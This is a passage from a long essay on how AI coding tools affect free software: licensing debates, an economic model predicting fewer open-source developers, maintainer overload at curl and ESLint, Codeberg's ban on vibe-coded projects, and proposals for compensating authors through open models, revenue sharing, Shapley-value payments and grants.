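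Some of the sharpest critics of AI companies don't object to training as such. Matthew Butterick, who helped bring the Copilot lawsuit, prefers the MIT licence for his own software. He wrote in *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me* that it makes no sense to hold AI to a different standard from people. He opposes licences that forbid training, because open source has never restricted what people use the code for, and because a better-behaved AI system might come along. He objects to losing the link between code and its licence. He wants a "chain of custody", in which every piece of code keeps its licence information as it passes through the model, so that users can see what they are getting and meet the terms. Nobody can yet do that for a model's general knowledge, but the demand is reasonable for recognisable copies.

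White also opposes stricter licences. She thinks many people who share their work freely have a moment of "wait, no, not like that" when a rich company profits from it. But no licence can exclude every unwelcome use and still be free, and AI companies train on fully copyrighted works anyway. White doesn't mind whether a child learns how compound interest works by reading a Wikipedia editor's article or by hearing the same explanation from ChatGPT, but she does mind if AI companies drain the projects that produce the knowledge, by overloading their servers and giving readers no reason to visit, donate or contribute. She wants the companies to credit their sources and help pay for the infrastructure. Authors who use permissive licences could make this modest demand without taking back any permission they have given.

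Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, welcomes easy rewrites. He had wanted chardet under a more permissive licence for years, and calls himself "very biased" about its rewrite. He has also begun his own replacement for readline, a GPL-licensed library for editing text in a terminal. He thinks the GPL works against the spirit of sharing because it restricts what people can do with the code. He admits that it probably doesn't feel good to have a machine rewrite your work and erase your authorship.

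Ronacher's position is consistent, because he accepts that AI can be used to reimplement closed software too. The company Vercel has been less even-handed. Ronacher notes that it was happy to use AI to reimplement bash, a GPL-licensed command-line program, but was visibly upset when someone did the same to its own framework, Next.js. Companies that defend AI rewrites of copyleft software should accept AI rewrites of their own.

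Stefano Maffulli goes further than Ronacher, writing in *AI is the final frontier of Copyleft* (All Things Open) that "Claude is more liberating than the GNU GPL." The GPL gives everyone the right to change a program, but most people can't program and can't afford to hire someone who can. With a coding agent, they can change the software themselves instead of waiting for a maintainer or vendor. Maffulli concedes in a postscript that the generated code may not last, and that it would be much better if the AI tools were open source too.

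He is right that the freedom to change software has been of little practical use to people who can't program. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the GPL. A coding agent can change a program much more easily if it has the source, and copyleft is why many programs still come with it. A user who relies on a closed model also depends on the company that runs it, whereas nobody can withdraw the GPL from a copy she already has.

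Maffulli's argument also leaves the authors' complaint largely unanswered, since a benefit to users doesn't show that a company treated the authors fairly. The argument does matter to copyleft authors who cared mainly about users' freedom, because a model that lets more people change the software they use gives these authors part of what they wanted. They can still object that the company has kept the model closed. An author who chose the MIT licence can't easily make that objection, because she agreed to let others build closed products from her code.

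## What happens to free software when people let a model use it for them?

Free software depends on people who write new libraries and repair old ones, and many of them get little in return except attention from users. A coding agent can find, install and adapt a library for a programmer who never learns its name, so its authors get no visit, question or thanks from that user. One economic model implies that the number of developers writing free software could fall by about three-quarters if most people used it this way. So far contributions have risen instead, and maintainers complain mainly that they can't check them all. The clearest loss of income is at Tailwind, a project that earned money from visitors to its website.

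### Why developers publish code in the model

The model comes from four economists, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. They use "vibe coding" for any use of a package through an AI agent, a broader meaning than Karpathy's. Without AI, the model works like this:

1. A developer pays to build a program before she knows how good it will be. Most programs turn out poor and a few turn out very good.
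2. Once she knows the quality, she decides whether to publish. Publishing has its own cost, which covers packaging, documentation and upkeep.
3. Each user brings her a small reward, such as reputation, a job offer, consulting work or the sale of a paid extra. She publishes if she expects enough users to cover the cost of publishing.
4. Developers build new software partly out of old software, so a larger and better stock of packages makes the next one cheaper.
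5. New developers keep joining until the reward they can expect only just covers the cost of building.

Even without AI, developers write too little free software, because they receive only a small part of what users gain and ignore the rest when deciding whether to start a project.

In the model, AI makes packages easier to use, which also makes new ones easier to build. But it also separates users from developers. If an agent installs dateutil for the programmer with the booking system, she gets her parser with less effort, but she doesn't read the documentation or report a bug. Koren and colleagues assume that dateutil's developers then get nothing from her.

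In this example, she still uses dateutil. If the AI writes a new parser instead, she no longer uses the library at all. Koren and colleagues leave that case out, so their model covers only part of what happens when people generate code instead of reading free software.

### An example with 70 per cent AI use

Suppose 70 per cent of users work through AI, so v, the share who do, is 0.7. The results also depend on four other numbers:

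- **β = 1/3** is the weight of existing software, as opposed to programmers' work, in building new software. It comes from studies of production in technology firms.
- **γ = 3** describes how unequal projects are in quality, with lower numbers meaning more unequal. It comes partly from the distribution of stars, which users give to projects they like on GitHub.
- **σ = 1.5** describes how readily users swap one package for another. It comes from a study of how the variety of video games affected sales of consoles.
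- **θ = 3** describes how readily people switch between using a package directly and using it through AI. It comes from the productivity trials by Peng and colleagues and Cui and colleagues.

For convenience, Koren and colleagues also define η = 1 − β/γ, which is 8/9 here.

In the short run, developers build with AI but users still come to the project directly, so the reward per user stays the same. The number of developers who build something, compared with the number before AI, is

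(1 − v)^(−β/(θη)) = 0.3^(−0.125) ≈ 1.16

There are 16 per cent more developers, but they compete for the same rewards, so the number of published packages doesn't change. The packages are slightly better, though, and users are about 5 per cent better off.

In the long run users switch to AI too. The reward per user falls to 1 − v of its old level, or 30 per cent, and the results reverse:

Developers: (1 − v)^(1 + β(1/σ − 1/θ)/η) = 0.3^1.125 ≈ 0.26

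User welfare: (1 − v)^((1/σ − 1/θ)(1 + β/(γη))) = 0.3^0.375 ≈ 0.64

The number of developers who build anything falls to about a quarter of what it was, and users get 64 per cent of the benefit they got before. That benefit combines the quality of packages, their variety and how easy they are to use. AI makes each package about 49 per cent more useful, but users have 30 per cent as many to choose from.

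Cheaper building can't make up for the lost reward because the saving is so small. With the stock of packages held fixed, AI multiplies the cost of building by (1 − v)^(β/θ), or about 0.87, a saving of roughly 12 per cent. To keep as many developers as before, the reward per user must stay above

(1 − v)^ω, where ω = (1/θ)/(1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

With these numbers, ω is 0.1 and 0.3^0.1 is about 0.89, so the allowable fall in the reward is about 11 per cent. The actual fall is 70 per cent. The saving is also temporary, because developers build with other people's packages. By the model's formulas, once most of those packages are gone, building new software costs 16 per cent more than before AI.

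### How much depends on one assumption

Koren and colleagues calibrated their model with numbers taken mostly from research on other subjects, then worked out what would follow. They didn't fit it to the history of free software or test it against later events, so the 70 per cent figure is an illustration. The model also gives no date for the long run, so a good year for free software can't refute it.

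The most important assumption is that rewards fall one for one with direct use, and some rewards plainly don't. According to a 2024 survey that Koren and colleagues cite, organisations contribute about $7.7 billion a year to free software, mostly as employees' working time. A company that pays an engineer to fix a library in its own product has the same reason to do so whether or not anyone else reads the documentation.

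Suppose half of the reward is of this kind and the other half still disappears with direct use. The reward per user then falls by 35 per cent instead of 70. The last column below shows the results of the same formulas.

| Before AI = 100 | Short run | Long run | Long run, half the reward safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per user | 100 | 30 | 65 |
| Developers who build something | 116 | 26 | 68 |
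| Published packages | 100 | 30 | 65 |
| Average quality | 105 | 95 | 101 |
| User welfare | 105 | 64 | 114 |

There are still far fewer developers, but users are now better off than before AI because easier use outweighs the loss of variety. With these numbers, users are worse off only if the reward per user falls by more than about 45 per cent. The much stricter 11 per cent limit is for keeping the old number of developers. The prediction that free software shrinks is therefore more robust than the prediction that its users suffer.

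The model also holds the number of users fixed. If AI doubled that number, and 70 per cent of them used packages only through AI, direct use would fall by 40 per cent instead of 70. Koren and colleagues acknowledge other gaps, such as not distinguishing applications, which people see, from infrastructure, which other programs rely on but few people notice. Someone who maintains an obscure library had few visitors even before AI, and so has few to lose, even if thousands of other programs use the library.

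### Stack Overflow and Tailwind

Koren and colleagues support their assumption with two cases in which people stopped going to the source. The first is Stack Overflow. They cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and others, which found that ChatGPT reduced activity there by about 25 per cent within six months, compared with similar sites whose users had little access to ChatGPT. The comparison makes it unlikely that the cause was common to all such sites, such as a slump in hiring programmers. It does less to rule out causes specific to Stack Overflow, such as its rules and moderation. Traffic has kept falling sharply since, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the later decline is due to AI.

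This is good evidence that people ask models questions they used to ask in public. It is weaker evidence about maintainers' rewards, because few maintainers earn a living from Stack Overflow, and some may be glad of fewer beginners' questions. But ChatGPT's answers are private, so other people can't find them later by searching, as they could with public answers.

Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages, is closer to the model. Its downloads have risen steadily, but its creator, Adam Wathan, reported in January 2026 that traffic to the documentation had fallen about 40 per cent since early 2023 and that revenue was down close to 80 per cent. Many users learned from the documentation that Tailwind's company also sells ready-made designs.

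The figures don't fit the one-for-one assumption very well, since revenue fell about twice as far as traffic, though they may not cover the same period. Lost visitors probably explain only part of the drop in revenue. A model can also generate the kind of page design that the company sells, so the company could lose customers even if they all still read the documentation. Competitors give similar designs away, and people who have paid once for lifetime access don't need to pay again. Koren and colleagues also show that questions about Tailwind declined on Stack Overflow, but that would have happened anyway as people left the site.

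Rising downloads are hard to interpret too. Automated systems often download a package again each time they test a program, so more testing by agents could raise the count without adding any users. Tailwind is still a serious warning for projects that depend on selling something to visitors, but one company isn't enough to tell how common the problem is.

### More contributions, and less certainty about who made them

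Studies of contributions since 2021 mostly show more activity, whereas we would expect fewer people to be writing free software if the long-run result had already arrived. Daniotti et al. found that AI use was associated with more commits, as did Agarwal and colleagues in projects where an agent was the first AI tool. Koren and colleagues note that the total number of changes pushed to public GitHub repositories is still growing.

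This is consistent with their short-run result, but equally consistent with no decline coming. None of these figures includes maintainers who have given up, and an AI-written commit may reflect very little dedication to a project. Better figures on AI's effects across free software will be hard to collect because each project governs itself, as Zorz notes in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026).

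The Linux Foundation, which supports many large projects, published a survey of maintainers in October 2026. Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* reports that 71 per cent thought AI lowered the barrier to contributing. But maintainers also estimated that 25 per cent of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI-generated work, rising to 31 per cent in larger projects. In projects with more than 50 contributors, 64 per cent of maintainers said that AI-assisted contributions made reviews take longer. These figures are maintainers' impressions, and weak human contributions are hard to distinguish from weak AI ones.

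ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, stopped paying outside contributors because of that difficulty. Starting in 2022, it set aside $1,000 a month, and later 10 per cent of its monthly income, for people outside its team who had made useful contributions. It paid out $7,900 in the first year and $24,680 in 2025, and considered this a success. ESLint's creator, Nicholas Zakas, says in *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) that the growing cost was not the problem.

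The ESLint team had decided that AI-generated work shouldn't qualify for the contributor pool, which was meant for people who had taken the time to learn how ESLint worked. It asked contributors to disclose their use of AI, but some didn't. As models improved, the team found it harder to tell which work was AI-generated. People began accusing contributors of using AI, in public comments and in private messages to Zakas, which "took the joy out of the contributor pool". By November 2026 AI-generated pull requests dominated the project, and the team closed the pool.

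ESLint had plenty of users and contributions. Its weekly downloads rose by 65 per cent during 2025, to about 71 million, according to ESLint (2026). But it lost a way of rewarding effort, because a pull request was no longer evidence of effort. Several future team members had also first come to the project through the pool. Zakas doesn't yet know whether people who contribute through AI will become as dedicated.

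The same problem affects the reputation that Lerner and Tirole thought rewarded programmers. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes contributions as a kind of currency, since recruiters look at them. He suspects that people now ask Claude to find interesting projects, look for faults in them and submit the fixes, to seem experienced in software they have never used. He admits that this is a cynical view and that some contributors are sincere. But if employers come to share the suspicion, a record of public contributions will be worth less, even to people who did the work themselves. This loss would occur even if users didn't stay away, so the model doesn't capture it.

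### How good reports overloaded curl

In the model, upkeep is part of the fixed cost of publishing, and AI doesn't change it. If AI doubled that cost, the number of published packages would halve, even with rewards unchanged. Events at curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, suggest that upkeep now takes much more work for at least some projects.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the project would stop paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January. Stenberg was proud of the programme, which had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000 since April 2019. By 2025, however, people were using AI to send in detailed reports of flaws that didn't exist. The share of reports that proved correct fell from over 15 per cent to under 5, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об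 уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), an article on the Russian site Linux.org.ru. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

Ending the payments didn't bring lasting relief, because the reports got better. The security team was so overloaded that it refused all new reports in July. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that AI-assisted reports were now "typically accurate and correct", though far too wordy, so he couldn't ignore them without leaving users at risk. About ten were arriving each day, according to his newsletter of 24 October 2026, and the team had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities to deal with.

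In slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg explained that reports are easy to generate, but each takes the team hours or days to assess, and good ones take longer than bad ones. If each took only four hours, ten a day would keep five people busy full time. He wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the main maintainers feel close to their limit. Since 26 October, curl has therefore handled all but the most serious reports in public, where anyone can help. It has also limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

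Google had a similar problem, even though it has more staff than any volunteer project. In October, it paused its rewards for reporting flaws in open-source software because its reviewers couldn't keep up with automated reports, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026).

Better reports make curl safer, and AI companies supply some of them directly. A curl maintainer enrolled the project in a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for important open-source projects. On 5 November the service sent one email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them minor, and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says that many came with a suggested fix and that someone else would probably have found the problems anyway. A company that sends fixes helps curl more than one that sends only complaints. But someone at curl still has to check each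 fix, and the project is short of maintainers' time.

### Codeberg's votes

Codeberg, a non-profit German site that hosts free software, is the most prominent project to oppose AI as a whole. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) explains two motions that Codeberg's members passed in July 2026. In the first, members promised that Codeberg would never train generative AI on its users' code or data, and called such technology incompatible with responsible free software. The second changed the terms of use to prohibit "vibe-coded projects", and passed by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions. About half of the active members voted on it.

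Several of Codeberg's reasons concern money. AI companies' crawlers slow its servers by requesting every page, including every way of filtering a list of bug reports and every past version of files that haven't changed. Anyone can download a whole project with a single command, so most of this traffic serves no purpose even for training. Codeberg's administrators spend time on defences, which also get in the way of real users. A type of storage drive that once cost Codeberg €700 now costs €3,700, an increase Codeberg blames on demand from AI companies.

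Codeberg also complains about projects with one developer and almost no users that take up as much computing time and storage as some of its largest communities. Donations pay for its hardware, and it doesn't want to spend them on what it calls ghost projects. Its last concern is that programmers used to share small tools and improve them together, but with AI they tend to write single-use software from scratch.

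That concern is about the case Koren and colleagues leave out, in which people stop using shared packages altogether. Codeberg offers no figures for it, and people have always written throwaway scripts. The ban also does little about Codeberg's other complaints. It won't stop crawlers or make drives cheaper, and a limit on storage and computing time would deal with wasteful projects whether a person or a model wrote the code. But members may reasonably want a site for software that people write together, and developers who disagree can host their projects elsewhere.

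### Cal.com closed its code, but most companies didn't

Cal.com, which makes an open alternative to the appointment-booking service Calendly, closed its source code in April 2026. The company explained that AI can now scan code for weaknesses, so publishing it is "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault" (quoted in Bleasel, 2026, *The value of open source*). It left a smaller version available under the MIT licence, without features such as team accounts.

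The security argument has some merit, since attackers can run the same scanners that overloaded curl. But curl's experience also supports the opposite conclusion, because outsiders who can read the code find flaws that the maintainers can then fix. Discourse, which makes software for online forums, publicly disagreed with Cal.com and kept its code open. Cal.com may also have had a commercial motive. Its product was a cheaper, open version of something people already paid for, and Bleasel thinks AI-made copies threaten this kind of business most, because customers can get the same advantages from a copy.

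Cal.com doesn't seem to be typical. For *The State of Commercial Open Source 2026* (2026), the Linux Foundation surveyed 225 founders and leaders of companies that build their business on open-source software. Of these, 72 per cent said AI's overall effect on them had been positive. Nearly twice as many had opened up more of their main product in response to AI as had closed it. Asked for their biggest competitive advantage, 57 per cent chose brand recognition and trust.

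These results are evidence against the idea that AI is destroying open-source businesses in general, but only weak evidence against the model, which is about developers whose reward depends on direct use. Most of the companies earn money in two or more ways, and a company can gain from AI because its own engineers work faster. Companies that had already failed couldn't answer the survey, and an unpaid maintainer might have answered very differently. A venture-capital firm, Serena, helped produce the survey, and its sponsors included Amazon's cloud business and Red Hat, which both sell services based on free software.

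### Was the code ever the main thing of value?

Hayden Bleasel, a developer, argues that companies have little to fear from cheap copies because anyone could always copy open-source code for free. In his view, the code's value came instead from the trust people have in code they can read, the ability to fix it, the community around it, a hosted version that saves users from running it themselves, and the people who understand the problem.

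Bleasel's best evidence is Anthropic's purchase of Bun, an MIT-licensed tool for running JavaScript. Bun had no revenue and Anthropic could have copied its code for free, so the company must have wanted the people who built it. Bleasel also describes vinext, Cloudflare's AI-assisted remake of the web framework Next.js. One security firm found 24 vulnerabilities in vinext in its first week. Vinext has improved since, but its agents check Next.js for changes every day, so it still relies on the Next.js team's work.

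He also gives a counterexample to the one-for-one assumption. Supabase sells hosting for its open-source database software, and AI tools now create more than 60 per cent of its new databases. Agents bring the company customers because somebody still has to run the database. Tailwind had no such service to sell, which may be why the two companies have fared so differently.

Bleasel is probably right about companies that sell hosting or expertise. He is less reassuring about everyone else, and says he wouldn't rely much longer on a licence to keep competitors away. Trust and community also depend on people who read the code, report faults and sometimes stay to help. Koren and colleagues worry about losing those people, and Bleasel's argument adds to that concern because it implies that the people matter more than the code.

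A library like dateutil has no hosted version to sell, and no company is likely to buy it for its staff. Agents may keep installing it for years, and may even send it corrections, but it will still need someone who knows why "03/04" is ambiguous and is willing to check the corrections.

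## How could the authors be repaid?

Free-software authors could get freedom, money or credit in return for the code used to train models. AI companies could start paying maintainers and labelling recognisable copies of their code now, without waiting for a court ruling. Open models would give copyleft authors most of what they wanted, but the authors probably can't force a company to release one if American courts keep treating training as fair use. Nobody can yet measure how much each author's code contributed to a model, so companies can't pay authors in exact proportion to their contributions.

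| Proposal | What authors would get | Who must act | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release models with their training data and code | Models that anyone can run, study and change | AI companies | Companies refuse, or can't lawfully share the data |
| Extend copyleft to models | The same, as a legal right | Authors, then courts | Training is fair use |
| Share subscription revenue by package use | Money for packages that agents install | AI companies | Agents write new code instead |
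| Pay for each author's effect on the model | Money for training code | AI companies | Nobody can measure the effect |
| Grants and free tools | Money or services, mostly for well-known projects | AI companies | Companies stop giving |
| Show matching sources | Credit for recognisable copies | AI companies | Most output has no single source |

### Releasing the models

In March 2026 the Free Software Foundation announced that Anthropic's training data apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a book about the foundation's founder, Richard Stallman, in which the foundation holds a copyright. It urged Anthropic and other developers to give users their complete models, with all the training inputs, settings and source code. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes the statement at length, though the statement is milder than that headline. The foundation said that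 if it ever took part in a lawsuit like *Bartz v. Anthropic* and found its licence violated, it would "request user freedom as compensation".

The book's licence lets anyone use it without payment but requires derivative works to be free too. The foundation could rely on that condition only if a model is a derivative work and training isn't fair use. Judge Alsup had already held that training Claude on books was fair use, and the settlement that followed was for pirated copies, at about $3,000 a book. If the foundation won, a court could award damages and order the company to stop infringing, but American copyright law doesn't provide for making a company publish its product under a free licence. A company might agree to publish its model to avoid an order to stop infringing, so the foundation would be more likely to get a free model through a settlement.

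Anthropic also couldn't lawfully share everything the foundation asked for, because even if fair use covers training on a novel, it would hardly cover sending every user a copy.

Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) describes an ideal system that avoids this problem. Its developers would train it only on identified, public data under free licences, and would release the model and all the software needed to build it on free terms. The system would warn programmers when it repeated training code and help them add the right notices. People would use it only to write free software. A free licence could hardly impose that last condition, because freedom 0 lets people run a program for any purpose. But the Conservancy's committee presents the statement as an ideal rather than a set of rules.

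In June 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy published more practical advice for people who already use closed assistants, in *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*. The Conservancy asks contributors to review generated code thoroughly, name the tool and version they used, and keep their prompts as if they were part of the source code. It supports projects that refuse AI contributions, but accepts closed assistants as a "strategic compromise" when they greatly speed up work on free software. It also recommends putting generated code under copyleft.

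This advice would keep more of the resulting code free, if copyright applies to that code at all. Saved prompts and a record of edits might also help, since they could show what a person contributed. But the advice wouldn't make AI companies give anything to the people who wrote their training data.

### Copyleft for models

Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2026), in *The case for contextual copyleft*, propose a more detailed version of Hong's idea, a licence that would turn the foundation's request into an obligation. Companies that trained a model on code under this licence would have to disclose the model's architecture and training data. Shanklin and colleagues want to discourage "open-washing", which Antipov (2026), in *Хватит халявы*, describes as calling a model open while keeping its training data and methods secret.

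They accept that the licence would work only if training on protected code isn't fair use, according to The Drop Times' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility*. Hong's licence has the same limitation. The Scholarly Kitchen (2025) similarly warns academics who expected non-commercial licences to stop AI companies from using their articles.

The approach has better prospects in the European Union, where authors can reserve their rights against commercial data mining. *Share Alike and ML*, a University of Amsterdam study, examines how an author could reserve her rights and then permit training on share-alike terms. A company would need her permission, and she could ask for an open model in return. She would still have to prove that the company used her code and persuade a court that the model adapts it.

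Winning that argument would create another problem. As *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) points out, each share-alike licence requires derivative works to carry the same licence. If a model were a derivative work of two libraries with incompatible share-alike licences, nobody could distribute it without breaking one of the licences. And if the model carried a share-alike licence, most of its output would have to carry it too. The programmer with the booking system could then distribute her new date parser only on those terms.

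### Can free software restrict training?

Free-software authors can't ban training outright and still call their software free. *Are ChatGPT and Other Similar Systems the Modern Lernaean Hydras of AI?* (2023) proposes adding such a ban to the MIT licence. Nobody could then use the code with a generative model, even as context, without the copyright holder's permission, so a programmer would need permission just to have an assistant explain the code. Fontana, the licence expert who defended the chardet rewrite, said that licences forbidding training would clearly violate the Open Source Definition, the standard for which licences count as open source. Brockmeier (2026), in *The exploitation paradox in open source*, reports Fontana's view that licences are "very brittle tools" for problems like this.

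A requirement to share the resulting model is easier to defend, because copyleft already works that way. If the requirement applied only when a company distributed a model or sold access to it, it would resemble the Affero GPL. If it also applied to models that people trained and used privately, it would take away their freedom to change a program without telling anyone.

The notice in Remind, a calendar program, forbids training unless all of the model's output is under version 2 of the GPL. Training on this one program would therefore determine the licence of everything the model generated, including unrelated software. Fontana replied on LWN that this was probably a different licence from the GPL, and questioned whether it was still free.

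Shanklin and colleagues also worry that people could misuse open models, and want regulation to deal with that. A free licence couldn't forbid such misuse. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called licences that forbid harmful uses of AI unethical and nonfree, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

### Models that are already open

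Developers can train models openly without a new licence or a court order. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model whose parameters and training code are released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The developers list every dataset and the version they used, and all the datasets are public. People can get third-party data from its original providers, so the developers don't have to redistribute all of it.

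Public data isn't necessarily free data, though, and FOSS Force reports that the Free Software Foundation won't call a machine-learning application free unless its training data is free too. The Apache licence also lets companies build closed products from Apertus, so copyleft authors would get an open model but no assurance that later versions would stay open.

Graham Lee, a programmer, argues in *Free Software and LLM Contribution Policies* that projects that refuse all AI-assisted work make it harder to promote models like Apertus. Matt Campbell, a developer who replied to him, said that thoughtful opponents object to training that disregards authors' licences or consent. A list of datasets doesn't meet that objection, because an author can learn from it that developers used her code even if they never asked her.

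Software Heritage (2023), a non-profit archive of public source code, tries to get more for authors by setting terms for using its collection. It wants developers who train on the archive to release their models openly, identify the files they used and, where possible, let authors withdraw before training starts. BigCode used the archive to build the training dataset The Stack v2. These terms don't depend on how courts treat training, but a company that dislikes them can collect code from GitHub instead.

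### Paying for use

Koren and colleagues suggest a "Spotify for open source", in which AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers based on how often agents load their packages. Coding tools already identify the packages they import, so audited figures would be cheap to collect. The companies would have to agree on a scheme, but they wouldn't need new technology or a ruling on copyright.

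Suppose a company has a million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and it sets aside 1 per cent, or $200,000 a month, for maintainers. If dateutil accounts for one in every thousand package loads, its maintainers get $200 a month. That may be more than they get from those users now. But in Koren and colleagues' example with 70 per cent AI use, each AI user would have to bring in at least 84 per cent as much as a direct user to keep as many developers as before.

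The scheme would pay dateutil's maintainers when a model installs their library, but not when it writes its own date parser, even if it learned how from their code. A fee for each import would make this worse, because a company could save money by having its agents avoid libraries. A fixed share of revenue wouldn't create that incentive. Maintainers could also try to earn more by splitting one library into five packages, or by having automated systems load it repeatedly, so the auditors would have to check for both.

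In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues (2018) made a broader proposal that covers everyone whose data helps to train AI. They thought companies treated data as capital to be collected as people went about their lives, when they should treat it as work that people deserve to be paid for. The argument is about bargaining power and giving people a reason to supply good data, and it doesn't require the labour theory of value. One suggested remedy is a union that would negotiate for the people who supply the data.

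A union of free-software authors would have little to bargain with. It couldn't take back old code, because companies already have copies. It could withhold new code, reviews and bug reports, but its members would have to stop working in public, which would hurt users as well as the companies.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) raises a further concern in its title. Payment could increase displacement by attracting better training data, which would produce a model that can replace more of the people who supplied it. A maintainer might accept that bargain for a large enough sum, but probably not for $200 a month.

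### How to divide a payment

A company that agrees to pay for training code could divide the money by Shapley value, a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing what a group produces together. Each member gets the average of what it adds over every order in which the members could join. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this method to pay copyright owners.

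Suppose a model earns $100 from its ability to handle dates, which it could learn from three libraries. A and B are date parsers that cover the same cases, so whichever the model learns from first adds $60 and the other adds nothing. C handles time zones and always adds $40.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| A, C, B | $60 | $0 | $40 |
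| B, A, C | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| B, C, A | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| C, A, B | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| C, B, A | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| **Average** | **$30** | **$30** | **$40** |

C gets more than either parser because nothing else can replace it, even though it adds less than a parser would on its own. A simpler rule would pay each library whatever the company would lose by leaving it out. A and B would then get nothing, since each can replace the other, and nobody would receive the $60 that date parsing earns.

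The Shapley method avoids that result, but developers of overlapping libraries still earn little each. With 83 interchangeable date parsers, roughly the number of counterparts that Meeus and colleagues found for some functions, each parser's author would get about 72 cents.

People could also exploit the method by publishing copies. If someone uploaded eight lightly edited versions of A, there would be ten interchangeable parsers earning $6 each. The copier would collect $48, and A and B would each earn $6 instead of $30. The company would have to detect the copies and decide which came first, which is difficult when free licences encourage people to publish changed versions.

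The shares also depend on who belongs to the group. The libraries earn nothing here unless a company trains and runs the model. If the company joins the calculation as a fourth member, the average over all 24 orders gives it $60, C $20, and A and B only $10 each. Whoever does the calculation must first decide whether the company belongs in the group or takes its share before the $100 reaches the authors.

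Even if everyone agreed on all of that, nobody could do the full calculation for a real model. The company would have to train a separate model for every possible combination of libraries and estimate what each model would earn. Three libraries have eight combinations, counting the empty one. Twenty have more than a million, and code models train on millions of repositories.

Researchers can use shortcuts, such as grouping many projects, sampling some of the orders, or estimating how a particular answer would change if one training file were given slightly more or less weight. But every file changes the same parameters during training, and its effect depends on what the model has already learned. A file that closely resembles the answer may have made little difference if thousands of others contained the same pattern. Any estimate for a single author would therefore be very rough, and she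 could not check it if the company kept its training data secret.

### What companies have given

AI companies have mostly avoided these calculations by making grants:

- **April 2025:** OpenAI announced a $1 million fund for open-source projects, which it would pay in credits for using its own models.
- **January 2026:** Anthropic promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, mainly for security.
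- **March 2026:** Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Google DeepMind, GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, according to It's FOSS's *Anthropic Just Handed Apache $1.5M to Secure the Open Source Stack*.
- **April 2026:** The Apache Software Foundation (2026) announced a $1.5 million donation from Anthropic.

The three grants from 2026 come to $15.5 million, about 0.2 per cent of the $7.7 billion that organisations already contribute to free software each year. If the companies had instead divided the grant money among the about 3,000 developers who account for most of the value in the Harvard study, each would have received one payment of about $5,200.

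FOSS Force asked whether Anthropic was paying back the open-source world or buying goodwill with its gift to Apache. It could be both, but the gifts don't look much like payment for training data. The money went to institutions for purposes such as security, and nobody based the amounts on the code the companies had used. One aim of the March grants was to help maintainers cope with AI-generated vulnerability reports, so part of that money goes toward a problem that AI created. The Apache donation helped start a three-year AI initiative, for which the foundation had $1.75 million of its $10 million goal at launch.

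Still, grants can pay people to check and repair code, which is the work free software lacks most. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*, welcomed the gift especially because the foundation had withdrawn an application for a US government grant a few months earlier. Longer commitments would help more than occasional gifts, since a foundation can't easily hire someone on money that may not come again. Small libraries like dateutil would also need a share, but they rarely have anyone to apply for it.

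Free tools are a cheaper form of help. GitHub lets maintainers of popular projects use Copilot without paying, and Anthropic scans important projects such as curl for faults. This helps only maintainers who are willing to use AI, and the company may gain a customer.

### Credit and opting out

A company could give credit by searching its training data for close matches to each answer and showing the programmer the project and licence of each match. The Conservancy's ideal system includes such a warning. It would give an author the notice she asked for when the model repeated her code, without anyone having to measure her influence on everything else. But the search would miss many functions that the model had reworded, as the tests of memorised code showed.

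Companies could also train only on code whose terms they can meet. For permissively licensed code, a cautious company would publish every copyright notice and licence with the model. The file would be enormous, but a program could assemble it if the model's developers had kept the notices. Companies that train a model on copyleft code could follow Dowland's suggestion and put all its output under the GPL.

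Developers often fail even to include the required licences and notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 124,278 chains in public repositories, from dataset to model to application, and found that 96.5 per cent of the datasets and 95.8 per cent of the models lacked the required licence text. When a model did have proper notices, only 5.75 per cent of applications kept them. Most of these developers could have complied by including a text file. The Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* notes that it is unclear how attribution requirements carry through training, but that uncertainty doesn't excuse leaving a licence out of a dataset.

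Opting out gives an author some control but no payment. Outside the European Union, it mostly depends on the company's goodwill. An author has to act before training, because nobody can cleanly remove one project from a finished model.

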